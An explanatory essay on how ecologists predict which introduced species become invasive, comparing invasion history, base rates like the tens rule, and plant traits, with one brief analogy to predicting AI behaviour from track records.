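# Why a record of past invasions predicts invasive species better than their traits, and what this suggests for predicting AI behaviour

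## What counts as invasive, and how predictors are compared

An invasive species is one that people have carried outside its native range and that then spreads there, often harming farmers or native wildlife. Most species that people move never do this. Ecologists have tried for decades to identify the few that will before anyone lets them in. In *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002), a US National Research Council committee wrote that a plant's record of invading places beyond its native range "remains the most reliable predictor of its ability to establish and ..." The committee thought the same of insects and plant diseases, provided that the hosts they use elsewhere also grow in the United States.

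The committee admitted that the idea is almost obvious. A fungus that attacks a variety of wheat in Australia will very probably attack the same variety in America. They supported the claim with cases like this and with a compendium of the world's worst weeds, in which the same species repeatedly appear as invaders. But they did not compare how often the record of past invasions and other clues predicted correctly. Anyone making that comparison has to define an invasion first, and then decide what counts as a good prediction of one.

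### From garden plant to invader

*Miconia calvescens* is a small tree from the rainforests of Central and South America, with leaves up to a metre long, dark green above and purple below. A botanical garden on Tahiti planted it for its leaves in 1937. Meyer and Florence (1996) recount in *The invasion of Miconia* that for decades nobody took much notice of it. In the early 1970s, botanists found it forming pure stands on the Taravao plateau, where someone had also planted it after 1937. The French botanist Jean Raynal called it the number one enemy of the Tahitian flora in 1973, and French Polynesia declared it a noxious species in 1990. By 1996 it covered more than two-thirds of Tahiti, and Meyer and Florence estimated that it directly threatened 70 to 100 native plant species, 40 to 50 of them endemic.

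Ecologists divide a history like this into four stages: introduction, establishment, spread and harm. Most plant ecologists use the definitions in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000), which describes the process as a series of barriers. (Zoologists mostly use a different scheme, as Blackburn and colleagues (2011) point out.) Introduction means that people carry a plant or its seeds across a major geographical barrier, outside its native range. The species is then called alien there. Many alien species remain casual, which means that they may breed occasionally but die out unless people keep bringing more. An alien species is established, or naturalised, once it maintains a population over many life cycles without help from people.

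Richardson and colleagues also require a plant to spread a certain distance before they call it invasive. It must produce offspring that themselves reproduce, more than 100 metres from the parents in under 50 years if it spreads by seed, or more than 6 metres away in three years if it spreads by roots and runners. The researchers concede that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

That definition deliberately leaves out harm. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 50 to 80% of invasive plants do enough damage to be called pests or weeds, and that perhaps 10% change the character of whole ecosystems. The rest spread without detectable harm, including thale cress, a small plant that geneticists grow in laboratories. By contrast, a 1999 US presidential order counts an alien species as invasive only if it harms, or is likely to harm, the economy, the environment or human health. People also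 use "invasive" loosely for any established alien species that spreads widely or does harm, so readers have to check which of these a given study counted.

Richardson and colleagues checked how 157 papers, mostly on woody plants, used the word "naturalised". Only 23% used it in its conventional sense, while 25% used it to mean just "alien" and 29% to mean "invasive". If a researcher compiles a list of invaders from such papers and looks for what predicts membership of the list, the results will partly reflect how botanists use these terms.

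### A clue for one stage can fail at the next

People took miconia across the Pacific because gardeners liked its big purple leaves, but that appeal doesn't show whether the tree could live there. Other features mattered once it arrived. An isolated tree can fertilise itself, and the seedlings tolerate deep shade. Birds eat the small berries and drop the seeds elsewhere, and two of the birds that do this on Tahiti are also introduced. The damage comes largely from the dense canopy, which leaves native plants beneath it too little light.

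One tree is weak evidence, but Moodley, Geerts and colleagues (2013), in *Different Traits Determine Introduction, Naturalization and Invasion Success In Woody Plants*, found a similar pattern across the Proteaceae, the family of proteas, banksias and macadamias. People have moved at least 402 of its 1,674 species outside their native ranges. Of those, 58 have naturalised without invading, and eight have become invasive by the 100-metre criterion. Moodley and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the Australian species, which include all eight invaders. One model compared naturalised species with those that had been introduced but had not naturalised, and the other compared invasive species with those that had only naturalised.

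In the two models, species with larger seeds were more likely to naturalise but less likely to invade, perhaps because a large seed feeds its seedling better while a small one travels further. Species that survive fire by resprouting were more likely to naturalise, and species that regrow from seed were more likely to invade. A study that combined the two steps could easily find no effect of seed mass or fire response.

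These effects are small and the data are limited. Seed mass accounted for only about 8% of the explanatory power of each model, and the second model is based on eight invaders, seven of which people plant as hedges or barriers. A large native range, by contrast, had an effect in the same direction in both models. Still, the difference between stages also appears outside proteas. For fishes in the North American Great Lakes, *A trait-centered approach to risk assessment of non-native fishes in trade* reports that similarity of climate best predicted which species established, whereas position in the food chain best predicted which ones did ecological damage, with top predators doing the most.

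A species' record must also match the stage being predicted. When the National Research Council committee listed what to ask about a plant, it included "history" at each of three stages, with a different meaning each time. For arrival, the committee asked whether inspectors have frequently and recently intercepted the plant outside its native range. For establishment, it asked whether the plant has naturalised anywhere, and for invasion, whether it has been invasive elsewhere. Many eucalypts in Africa and the Americas have naturalised but have not invaded by the criterion of Richardson and colleagues, so they have a strong record of establishment but a weak record of invasion.

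### Four kinds of predictor

Suppose an official in Honolulu had to decide whether to allow miconia in 1961, when it first reached the city as an ornamental. She could have started from the base rate, the share of earlier introductions that became invasive, which is the same for every species. An old rule of thumb puts the success rate at about one in ten for each stage of invasion. She could have looked at the tree's traits, which are measurable properties of the species itself, such as seed mass, growth rate or age at first reproduction. She could also have used climate matching, which scores how closely Hawaii's temperatures and rainfall resemble those of the places where miconia already lives.

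As a last resort, she could have checked the species' invasion history, meaning whether, or how often, it had already established or become invasive in another region outside its native range. In 1961 she would have found no sign of invasion, since miconia had been on Tahiti for 24 years and nobody had reported any trouble. Ten or fifteen years later, the same search would have correctly identified it as invasive. *Strategy to control the invasive alien tree Miconia calvescens in Pacific islands* (2011) reports that the tree escaped from gardens in Tahiti, Hawaii and New Caledonia and formed dense single-species stands in all three. The paper puts the area it now occupies at more than 80,000 hectares in French Polynesia, 10,000 in Hawaii and 140 in New Caledonia, which it reached only in the 1970s.

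That definition needs the words "outside its native range" because a species can behave differently there than it does at home. The invasive-species database of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) cites a botanist who knew miconia in tropical America and wrote that it never forms single-species stands there. Even an accurate account of the tree in its native range would have misled the official.

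On Tahiti in 1937, miconia was a first-time invader, a species that invades with no earlier record as an alien, so there was no invasion history to use as a predictor. Propagule pressure, the number of individuals that people release in a region and the number of times they release them, complicates the use of all four predictors. It describes the introduction and only indirectly the species, but it can make a mediocre coloniser look like a good one. Quarantine services often combine several kinds of information in a screening system, a fixed set of questions or rules for deciding whether to accept a species, reject it or study it further.

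### Testing a predictor on old introductions

Researchers compare predictors using past introductions, because they can't release hundreds of foreign plants into the countryside to see which ones take over. They list the species that people brought into a region long ago, including those that failed, and record each one's candidate predictors, whether it established and whether it became invasive. They then fit a statistical model to some of the species and use it to classify the rest. If the list is short, they may leave out one or a few species at a time and repeat the process until every species has been classified by a model fitted without it.

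This is a test because the model is judged on species held back from the fitting. With 14 traits and eight invaders, as in the Proteaceae data, some combination of traits will separate the invaders from the rest by luck. Moodley and colleagues report that their invasion model accounted for 36% of the variation in outcomes (strictly, of the deviance, a measure of misfit). That figure measures how well the model fits the species used to build it, not how often it predicts new ones correctly.

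Even a properly held-back test is affected by errors in its list of species. Any study of Tahiti with data up to 1960 would have classed miconia as harmless, because it took three decades to invade. The 2002 committee had the same difficulty with species that had bad records elsewhere but had entered the United States repeatedly without becoming a problem. It attributed this partly to chance and noted that such species might still invade. But if a later invasion is always possible, no prediction of invasion ever has to count as a false alarm, so a study can measure accuracy only if it sets a closing date.

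*Residence time, native range size, and genome size predict naturalization among angiosperms*, a study of plants introduced to Australia, warns that candidate predictors tend to be correlated, which makes it hard to tell which of them accounts for naturalization. It also warns that trait data are most complete for cultivated species and for economically damaging invaders. Invasion history needs particular care over dates. A species' record looked up today will include invasions that came after the introduction under study, so a test based on that record uses information that no official had at the time.

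### Scoring the predictions

Take an imaginary 100 introduced species, of which 10 turn out invasive, and a test that flags 27 of them as dangerous.

| | Became invasive | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Cleared | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of invaders that the test flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-invaders that it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged species that become invasive, here only 9 of 27, or one in three.

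The gap arises because harmless species are so numerous that a modest error rate among them swamps the true alarms. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

If the test stays the same but *b* is 2%, roughly the share of introduced Proteaceae that have become invasive, the value drops to about 8%, and eleven of every twelve flagged species are harmless. If *b* is 50%, the value rises to about 82%. Samples with such a high share of invasive species are not rare in research; a much-cited study of pines used 24 species, half of them invasive. A test that appears very accurate in such a sample may raise mostly false alarms at a border.

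Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be just as misleading. The test in the table gets 81 of 100 species right, while a rule that clears every species gets 90 right but catches no invaders. Whether two false alarms for each real invader is acceptable depends on how much is lost by refusing a garden plant and how much harm is done by admitting a miconia. The committee therefore preferred to speak of risk, the likelihood of an event multiplied by its consequences.

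### Explaining an invasion and predicting one

The committee wrote that "prediction in this sense is not explanation." An explanation identifies why something happened, while a prediction gives the likelihood that something will happen and can be good even if the cause is unknown. An official who turned miconia away in 1980 because it had invaded Tahiti would have been right even if she knew nothing about its berries or shade-tolerant seedlings.

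An explanation can be sound and still predict poorly. The committee cites work by Goodwin and colleagues on European plants in New Brunswick, in which height and flowering period were significant parts of a model whose predictions were no better than random. People who have to predict what an AI system will do face a similar choice between inspecting its internal workings and relying on the record of how it and its predecessors have behaved.

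Knowing the cause sometimes helps. The root-rot pathogen *Phytophthora* kills many Proteaceae, and few of the very susceptible species have naturalised. Only resistant species have become invasive, though there were too few invaders for this difference to be statistically significant. Moodley and colleagues think that trait correlations alone have little predictive power for risk assessment, but that they become useful when the mechanism behind them is understood, as it is here.

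The committee that ranked the record of past invasions first among predictors still judged that neither the record nor traits gave an adequate basis for comprehensive prediction. It called for a wide network of experimental gardens, where researchers could watch how a plant behaves in surroundings new to it. It worried most about species with no immigration history.

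## How many introduced species become invasive: the tens rule and its tests

An official who knows only that someone wants to import a plant can still ask how often earlier imports caused trouble. The usual answer is the tens rule, which the British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed with Brown in 1986 and returned to in his 1996 book *Biological Invasions*. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, state it in three steps. About 10% of the species that people carry beyond their native range escape or are released into the wild, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established species become invasive or turn into pests.

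Under the tens rule, of 1,000 imported species, 100 escape, 10 establish and one becomes a pest. The chance of becoming a pest is therefore one in ten only for a species that has already established. It is 1% for a species that has just escaped and 0.1% for one that has been imported but has not escaped. These figures are easy to confuse because "introduced" in the tens rule means already in the wild, a narrower sense than Richardson and colleagues give the word.

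Williamson's 10% was approximate. He allowed anything from 5% to 20% at each step, partly to cover statistical uncertainty. The difference compounds over the three steps, so one import in 8,000 becomes a pest at 5% a step, and one in 125 at 20%.

The tens rule fitted British plants adequately, but Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis covered only small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Because the rule isn't based on a theory of why species fail, ecologists could only find out whether it holds elsewhere by counting.

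### Counting animals and plants

The tens rule is least accurate for vertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. So roughly one in four introduced species spread, whereas the tens rule predicts one in a hundred.

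A later worldwide analysis, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008), gave an even higher figure for mammals. It found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established, and that 63% of the established mammals and 34% of the established birds had become invasive. Multiplying these averages gives about 50 invasive species for every 100 mammal species introduced, and 17 for every 100 bird species.

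One likely reason is that people often release mammals and birds on purpose, sometimes in large numbers and more than once. Jeschke could not check this because he had no worldwide data on propagule pressure. Insects provide limited evidence for the same explanation. The National Research Council committee estimated that about 10% of introduced insect species establish, compared with about 33% of those that biologists carefully select and release to control pests.

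Jeschke and colleagues then searched the scientific journals for tests of the rule and found 74. Fifty were about establishment, 17 about the step from establishment to spread or pest status, and only seven about the first step, from transport into the wild. They counted a result as support if the success rate fell within Williamson's range of 5 to 20%, as evidence against the rule if it exceeded 25%, and as undecided otherwise. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule, even though the scoring was lenient, since a success rate of 1% would have counted as undecided. The rule was supported more often for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but no group had more than half of its tests support it.

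In 2018 Jeschke and Pyšek repeated the exercise as a meta-analysis, which pools the measured rates, using 102 tests from 65 publications. They found that the rule lacked empirical support and proposed a 25% rule for plants and invertebrates, as Wright and Au (2026) recount in *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. For vertebrates they proposed 50%. These numbers fit the data better, but each is still a single average for a very large group of species.

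Jeschke worked on all of these tests, but Pfadenhauer and Bradley made the largest count of plants independently. Their database covered 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants, and they looked only at the last step, the share of established species that do harm. This share averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents. Among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, it ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. Rates were higher on islands than on mainlands. They were also higher in the tropics, although many ecologists expected the species-rich ecosystems there to resist invaders.

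A large part of the gap between countries and continents is probably arithmetic. Suppose two neighbouring countries have the same ten established plants, and a different one is invasive in each. Each country has a rate of 10%, but the two together have a rate of 20%, because a species counts as invasive if it does harm in either country.

NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from Pfadenhauer and Bradley's research centre, suggests a "twenties rule" as a better worldwide rule of thumb, but reports an average of 11.1% for the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces. For established plants, the tens rule would be about right in Boston but could be wrong by a factor of three in Honolulu.

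### What goes into the count

This variation comes partly from the species and the places, and partly from what people decide to count. How much these decisions matter is visible in Britain, where several bodies have made counts.

*Pressure from invasive species*, an official indicator from JNCC, the British government's conservation adviser, reports 3,343 non-native species in Great Britain. Of these, 2,074 have established, and the indicator classes 195 as invasive because they harm native wildlife. That is 9.4% of the established species, close to Williamson's figure. A newer edition counts only 108 harmful species that occupy at least a tenth of Britain's land area or coastline, so requiring wide spread as well as harm lowers the rate to about 5%.

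The share is lower still for plants alone. According to British Wildlife's *Non-native invasive plants in Britain* (2010), a 2005 audit of England listed 1,892 non-native plants and described only 66 (3.5%) as having a negative environmental impact. The audit's list included plants that had never established, so this percentage is based on a different total.

The same problem appears in worldwide figures. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2023) summarises an assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, which counted more than 37,000 alien species and found documented harm for 3,500. The harmful share was 6% for plants and 22% for insects, though Peyton and colleagues give the 22% as the figure for all invertebrates. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database lists about 24% of its plants as invasive. Both counts define invasion by harm, yet their plant figures differ fourfold. Counting only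 species with documented damage gives a lower figure than compiling species that somebody has listed as invasive, which may explain part of the gap.

Failed introductions are harder to count than successful ones. By JNCC's figures, 62% of Britain's non-native species have established, six times what the tens rule predicts for escaped species. This percentage is too high because most failures, such as a seedling that came up beside a Victorian garden wall and died the next winter, left no record. Compilers also leave failures out deliberately. In an audit for Natural England, the government's conservation agency for England, 1,177 of 1,413 listed species (83%) had established. The auditors warned that this did not reflect the real balance of successes and failures, because they had excluded many casual plants.

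Unrecorded failures distort the establishment rate most. They matter less for the last step, where a researcher needs to know only which established species do harm. This is one reason to trust Pfadenhauer and Bradley's figures more than a rate that starts from introduction. The high rates for mammals and birds may be partly due to unrecorded failed releases.

Old sales records are one way to identify introduced species that did not become invasive. *Introduction and Spread of Invasive Species Trade as a Pathway* (2022) reports a study of garden plants that used the catalogues of eight leading British nurseries, printed between 1854 and 1869, to draw a random sample of 600 species that had not invaded. The study compared these with 403 ornamentals that had escaped from gardens and grew in at least 15 places in the British Isles. The catalogues prove that the 600 species were offered for sale,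 so each had a chance to escape. This sample is useful for finding out how escapees differ from the rest, but it can't supply a base rate, because its 40% share of escapees only reflects how many species the researchers put in each group.

### Eighty years in Hawaii

A good estimate requires a list of every species people planted, including those that never spread, and enough time for the slow ones to spread. Hawaii's plant records come close to meeting both conditions. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, used a checklist of 7,866 ornamental species cultivated there between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420 (5.3%) had naturalised. A conservation project classed 141 of the 420 as weeds, and the state of Hawaii listed 39 as noxious.

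Under the tens rule, about 10% of species pass each step. There are two steps from garden to naturalisation, so the rule predicts about 79 naturalised species, but the actual number was five times that. For the last step, from naturalised to pest, the result depends on which official label defines a pest. Noxious species make up 9% of the naturalised species, close to the rule's 10%, while weeds make up 34%.

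Schmidt and Drake then divided the species by date of introduction, using the year a botanist first collected each plant in Hawaii as an estimate.

| First collected in Hawaii | Naturalised | Weeds | Noxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80 years before 1999 | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| Less than 80 years before 1999 | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Of the 815 species in the older group, 253 have naturalised. These plants were about seven times as likely to have naturalised as the newer ones. Schmidt and Drake think that naturalisation may level off at around this age, and that the older group therefore gives the best estimate of Hawaii's true rates. If so, the 5.3% for the whole list is low mainly because most of the plants have not had enough time to naturalise. Schmidt and Drake also cite average lags of well over a century for Brandenburg in Germany and for South Australia, so eighty years isn't extreme.

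There are two reasons to be careful with the 31%. First, we can use it to forecast what today's young introductions will do only if they resemble the old ones, as Schmidt and Drake acknowledge. Second, a plant that gardeners have grown since the 1880s has probably had more gardens to escape from, as well as more years to escape.

The other problem is that the checklist gives a year of first collection for only 44% of the species. Subtracting the dated species from the totals shows that only 45 of the roughly 4,400 undated species (1%) had naturalised, compared with about 11% of the dated ones. Botanists probably collect a plant more readily once it is growing wild, so the dated species overrepresent naturalised ones, and 31% is likely too high for all the ornamentals of that age. The comparison between old and new introductions is more reliable, since both groups consist of dated species.

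Even with that discount, time matters a great deal, as it did for miconia on Tahiti.

### What the base rate does to a prediction

These disagreements affect every other predictor, because positive predictive value depends on the base rate. A very good test might catch 90% of future invaders and wrongly flag 10% of the species that would never invade. The table applies this test to 1,000 species at several of the base rates above, rounded.

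| Base rate | Where a rate like this appears | Invaders flagged | Harmless species flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Tens rule, from escape to pest | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2% | Weeds among all Hawaiian ornamentals | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 11% | Weeds among the older Hawaiian ornamentals | 99 | 89 | 53% |
| 20% | "Twenties rule" for established plants | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | Invaders among introduced mammals | 450 | 50 | 90% |

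This test flags 90% of invaders and 10% of harmless species, so a flag multiplies the odds that a species is an invader by nine. If 2% of species are invaders, the odds before the test are 2 to 98. A flag raises them to 18 to 98, a probability of about 16%. If 20% are invaders, the odds start at 20 to 80 and a flag raises them to 180 to 80, a probability of about 69%.

The two Hawaiian rows cover the same islands and the same kind of plant. Five in six of the test's flags would look like false alarms if we counted all the ornamentals up to 1999, but fewer than half would if we counted only the older plants. In practice the test's error rates would change too, because some of the apparent false alarms would turn out to be invaders that had not yet started to spread.

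The official also has to pick a base rate for the right stage of invasion. NE CASC advises places with high invasion rates, such as tropical islands, to adjust their risk assessments to identify 20% or more of incoming species as likely invaders. But Pfadenhauer and Bradley measured their rates among established plants, and most incoming plants never establish. Of everything that Hawaiians planted, 2% became weeds overall, and 11% did in the older group. A quarantine officer who started from 20% would be assuming that every plant in the shipment will establish.

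Ecologists disagree about whether border screening is worth its cost. Hulme (2003) argues in *Biological invasions* that screening needs to distinguish invasive species from others more accurately where wrongly refusing a species costs more than wrongly admitting one.

A base rate can't distinguish invasive species from harmless ones. Suppose an official is shown one of each, drawn at random, and asked which is the invader. The tens rule gives both species the same probability, so she can only guess, and she would be right half the time. The same is true of the twenties rule, and would be true even of a perfectly measured local rate. A better base rate changes how many invaders she should expect among the next thousand plants, but it doesn't help her identify them.

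Schmidt and Drake tested their Hawaiian models on this task, using species that they had held back from the fitting. Time since introduction did well for a measure that includes no biology, picking out the naturalised species 82% of the time on its own. But it can't help officials screen plants at the border, because new arrivals have not yet spent any time in the country. Two traits that officials can look up before a plant enters did nearly as well. Seed mass and chromosome number relative to close relatives, used together, ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time for naturalised species and 82% of the time for noxious ones.

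## Comparing the traits of invaders and non-invaders

The success of seed mass as a predictor in Hawaii fits the old hope that an official could recognise an invader from a description of the plant. In 1965 the botanist Herbert Baker described an "ideal weed", an imaginary plant with all the advantages a weed could have, and he revised the description in 1974. *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes* (Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo) summarises it as a plant that grows fast, produces a lot of seed and multiplies vigorously without seed, for example from its roots. Baker's ideal weed could also fertilise itself, so a single seed could start a population.

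The list would be useful to an official if most plants with these traits invaded and few plants without them did. In *Getting the Right Traits*, Moravcová, Pyšek and colleagues (2015) tested part of the list on 93 herbs that reached the Czech Republic after 1500. Of these, 41 are invasive, meaning they currently spread over long distances, and the other 52 have naturalised but do not spread this way. The researchers counted seeds in the field, timed how long they floated and pressed them against wild boar fur to see how many stuck. They then fitted a classification tree, which splits the species into two groups at the trait value that best separates invaders from the rest, and splits those groups again if that improves the separation.

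The tree based only on traits of reproduction and dispersal had just one split. Of the species whose densest populations produced more than 37,700 seeds per square metre, 79% were invasive, compared with 36% of the others. So Baker was right that invaders tend to produce more seed, but this rule misclassified 30 of the 93 species, or 32%. Calling every species non-invasive would have misclassified 44%.

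*A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability but Pronounced Variability* (Klonner, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) tested other items on Baker's list, with mixed results. It covered 1,402 non-woody plants native to Austria and counted 305 as invasive elsewhere in the world because a global compendium listed them as environmental weeds. Annuals and plants of disturbed ground were more likely to be invasive, as Baker would have expected. But whether a plant fertilises itself made no detectable difference, and reproductive traits as a group explained less than any other group of traits. Klonner and colleagues suggest that self-fertilisation may matter mainly at the start of an invasion, while the population is small, which a study of fully invasive plants would miss.

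### The case of the pines

The strongest evidence that traits predict invasiveness comes from a single genus. In *What attributes make some plant species more invasive?* (1996), Marcel Rejmánek and David Richardson compared the 12 invasive and 12 non-invasive pines mentioned earlier. The invasive pines had lighter seeds, a shorter juvenile period (the time before a tree first produces seed) and fewer years between large seed crops. Each of these traits plausibly speeds up an invasion, because lighter seeds travel further on the wind and early, frequent crops shorten the time between generations.

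Rejmánek and Richardson combined the three traits in a discriminant function. This is a formula that multiplies each trait by a weight, adds up the results and classifies a species by whether the total falls above or below a cutoff. A statistical procedure chooses the weights that best separate the two known groups. A simplified version, with weights invented for illustration, might be

score = 10 − (seed mass in milligrams ÷ 20) − (juvenile period in years ÷ 3) − (years between large crops),

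where a score above zero means "invasive". Take an imaginary pine with 20-milligram seeds that first seeds at six years old and has a large crop every two years. It scores 10 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 5, so the formula classes it as invasive. Another has 200-milligram seeds, first seeds at 18 and has a large crop every five years. It scores 10 − 10 − 6 − 5 = −11, well on the harmless side. Because the formula adds the traits together, a pine with rather heavy seeds can still count as invasive if it matures early enough.

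Pines are unusually well suited to such a formula. Richardson's *Pinus* (2006) points out that people have spread most of the 111 species around the world and documented what became of them, so researchers can label a species as invasive or not with some confidence. He counted 30 naturalised and 21 invasive pines, and the same kind of life-history traits distinguished the invaders. Pines also share most of their biology, whereas a comparison between a pine and a daisy would mix the effect of seed mass with hundreds of other differences. Lloret (2005) notes that comparing close relatives reduces this problem, but the conclusions apply to fewer species.

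Rejmánek and Richardson later found that other conifers largely fitted the formula's predictions. Many rare and endangered conifers have the opposite traits to the invaders. *Pinus maximartinezii*, for example, has large seeds and a long juvenile period. The stone pine, *Pinus pinea*, and the yew are exceptions. They have the traits of non-invaders but spread anyway, because birds or other vertebrates carry their seeds, and heavy seeds are a handicap only for trees that rely on the wind.

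### Real differences and overlapping species

For plants in general, most of which are not pines, the best evidence for using traits comes from a meta-analysis by van Kleunen, Weber and Fischer, published in 2010. They pooled 117 studies that had measured invasive and non-invasive plants under the same conditions, covering 125 invasive species and 196 others. They counted an alien plant as invasive if it spreads and either does harm or becomes very abundant locally. For each pair of species, they divided the difference between their averages for a trait by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual plants vary, and made a small correction for sample size, so that traits such as leaf chemistry and plant height could be compared on one scale.

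Invaders had higher values than non-invaders in all six groups of traits: physiology, leaf area, the share of growth that goes into shoots, growth rate, size, and fitness, which includes seed production. The researchers found only mild signs that journals had favoured positive results. These differences are good evidence that invasions are not pure accident.

The 117 studies are weaker evidence that an official could use traits to pick out invaders, because in 111 of them the non-invasive plants were natives of the invaded region. Such a comparison helps to show why an invader beats its neighbours, but the official has to distinguish one foreign plant from another. In the other six studies, which compared invasive foreign plants with non-invasive ones, the invaders were clearly ahead only in size and fitness. With so few studies, differences in other traits could have gone undetected. Van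 Kleunen and colleagues asked for more comparisons of this kind because weed screening depends on them.

Even a well-established difference between averages can leave most individual species hard to classify. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve among both invasive and harmless species, with the same spread in each group, and an official flags every species above the midpoint between the two averages. The table shows how well this works if 10% of the species are invaders.

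| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations across species | Invader ranks above a harmless species | Invaders flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% | 14% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 37% |

A study with enough species will find any of these gaps statistically significant. Adding species makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between invaders and non-invaders. Even at a gap of one standard deviation, which is large for a biological trait, four out of five species flagged as invaders are not invaders.

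### A trait can help in one place and not in another

Averages also hide differences between the stages of an invasion. A trait such as seed mass in the Proteaceae can help a plant at one stage and have no effect, or do harm, at another. Moravcová and colleagues cite an earlier study of Central European plants in which the size of a plant's native range and its tolerance of different climates determined whether it became an alien anywhere. Biological traits affected this only indirectly, but height, early flowering and the ability to disperse in several ways directly affected whether a plant went on to become an invasive weed. They also cite evidence that a small genome helps plants to naturalise but does not distinguish the invasive ones from the rest.

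The effect of a trait also depends on where the plant grows. In the Czech Republic, height was the only trait that predicted how much ground an alien herb covers. Species over a metre tall covered an average of 17.6% of the ground in the vegetation plots where they grew, while shorter ones covered 7.4%. Palma, Vesk and colleagues (2021), in *Plant functional traits reflect different dimensions of species invasiveness*, expected the same in the Australian state of Victoria but found no consistent effect of height in their model of local abundance. They think this is because much of Victoria is seasonally dry and poor in nutrients. Growing taller than neighbouring plants gives better access to light, which is less of an advantage where plants are mainly short of water or nutrients.

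The pine formula has a similar limit. Rejmánek and Richardson found that conifers with seeds lighter than 5 milligrams regenerate or invade mostly on wet ground, preferably bare mineral soil. A light seed raises a tree's score everywhere, but it is an advantage only where the seedling can survive on the small amount of food in the seed.

The meta-analysis gives this argument only partial support. Invaders' lead in growth rate and physiology was larger in the tropics than in temperate regions, though few of the studies were tropical. But in studies that grew plants in more than one environment, invaders' average lead did not depend on whether conditions were favourable or stressful. The environment can strongly affect the difference between a particular pair of species, and these effects can still cancel out when averaged over many pairs. The average is therefore more useful for a general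 theory than for an official deciding about one plant in one place.

### Several ways to be invasive

If all invaders resembled Baker's ideal weed, they would be more alike than plants in general. Klonner and colleagues expected to find this in Austria. They treated each trait as a dimension, so that every species had a position, and compared how widely the 305 invaders were scattered with the scatter in 1,000 random samples of 305 species from the whole flora. The invaders were more varied than the random samples.

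Part of the reason is that a species can succeed as an invader in different ways. It can spread fast, occupy a large area, tolerate a wide range of environments or become abundant locally. Palma and colleagues measured all four for 251 alien herbs in Victoria. Tall plants with light seeds spread fast. So did plants with heavy seeds, if the seeds had hooks or flesh that let animals carry them. Plants with heavy seeds also tended to be more abundant locally, probably because their seedlings survive competition. If a study only compares the seed weights of invaders and non-invaders, its result will therefore depend on which type of invader is more common on its list.

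Lists of invasive species differ widely. Palma and colleagues sorted the same 251 herbs with six existing classifications, and the number of invaders ranged from 27, on the state's list of noxious weeds, to 233, on an inclusive version of an ecological ranking. Taller plants were more likely to count as invasive on one inclusive list and less likely on another. No trait had a consistent effect across all six classifications. The models for the four measured types of success were hardly better, each explaining less than 15% of the variation.

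The Czech herbs show how a single model can include several routes to invasion. When Moravcová and colleagues added height, life history and time since arrival to the traits available to their tree, it grew more branches and misclassified 23% of the species, down from 32%. In the larger tree, about two-thirds of herbs taller than 0.8 metres were invasive, whatever their seeds were like. Among shorter herbs, 90% of those with light seeds that stuck well to boar fur were invasive, as were 71% of those whose seeds stuck poorly but were very numerous. Only 10% of the short herbs without any of these advantages were invasive.

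The tree does better than a checklist like Baker's could, because it lets one trait make up for another. But it splits 93 species into smaller and smaller groups, so the 90% describes only a handful of plants. Moravcová and colleagues repeatedly held back a tenth of the species to keep the tree from growing too large. They didn't test it on the herbs of another country, where its exact thresholds might fail.

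### When a "trait" measures opportunity

In Goodwin and colleagues' study of European plants in New Brunswick, a plant's height and flowering period did not predict whether it was invasive. The size of its range in Europe was a better predictor and classified 70% of the test species correctly.

Range size is an ambiguous predictor. A plant that grows from Portugal to Russia probably tolerates many climates, but it also grows near more ports, farms and gardens, so people are more likely to carry it away. The Austrian study has the same problem. Its best model explained about 46% of the variation in which plants had become invasive, a good figure for this kind of research. The strongest predictor was whether a plant grows below the mountain zone, followed by its preference for rich soil, its presence in farmland and waste ground, and how common it is. Height explained only about 5%. Lowland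 plants of farms and roadsides may be better suited to disturbed ground abroad, but they also grow where people pick up seeds by accident. Since the study compared invaders with the rest of the native flora, its 1,097 "non-invaders" probably include many plants that people have never taken abroad.

The most recent large model of this kind predicts invasive mosquitoes. *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential* (Pabst, Sousa and Capinha, 2026) analysed 169 species that carry human diseases. People have introduced 46 of these species beyond their native ranges, and 29 have established there. The study described each species by its breeding sites, the animals it bites, the climate of its native range and similar measures. It then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. The prediction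 for each species came from a model fitted to the other 168.

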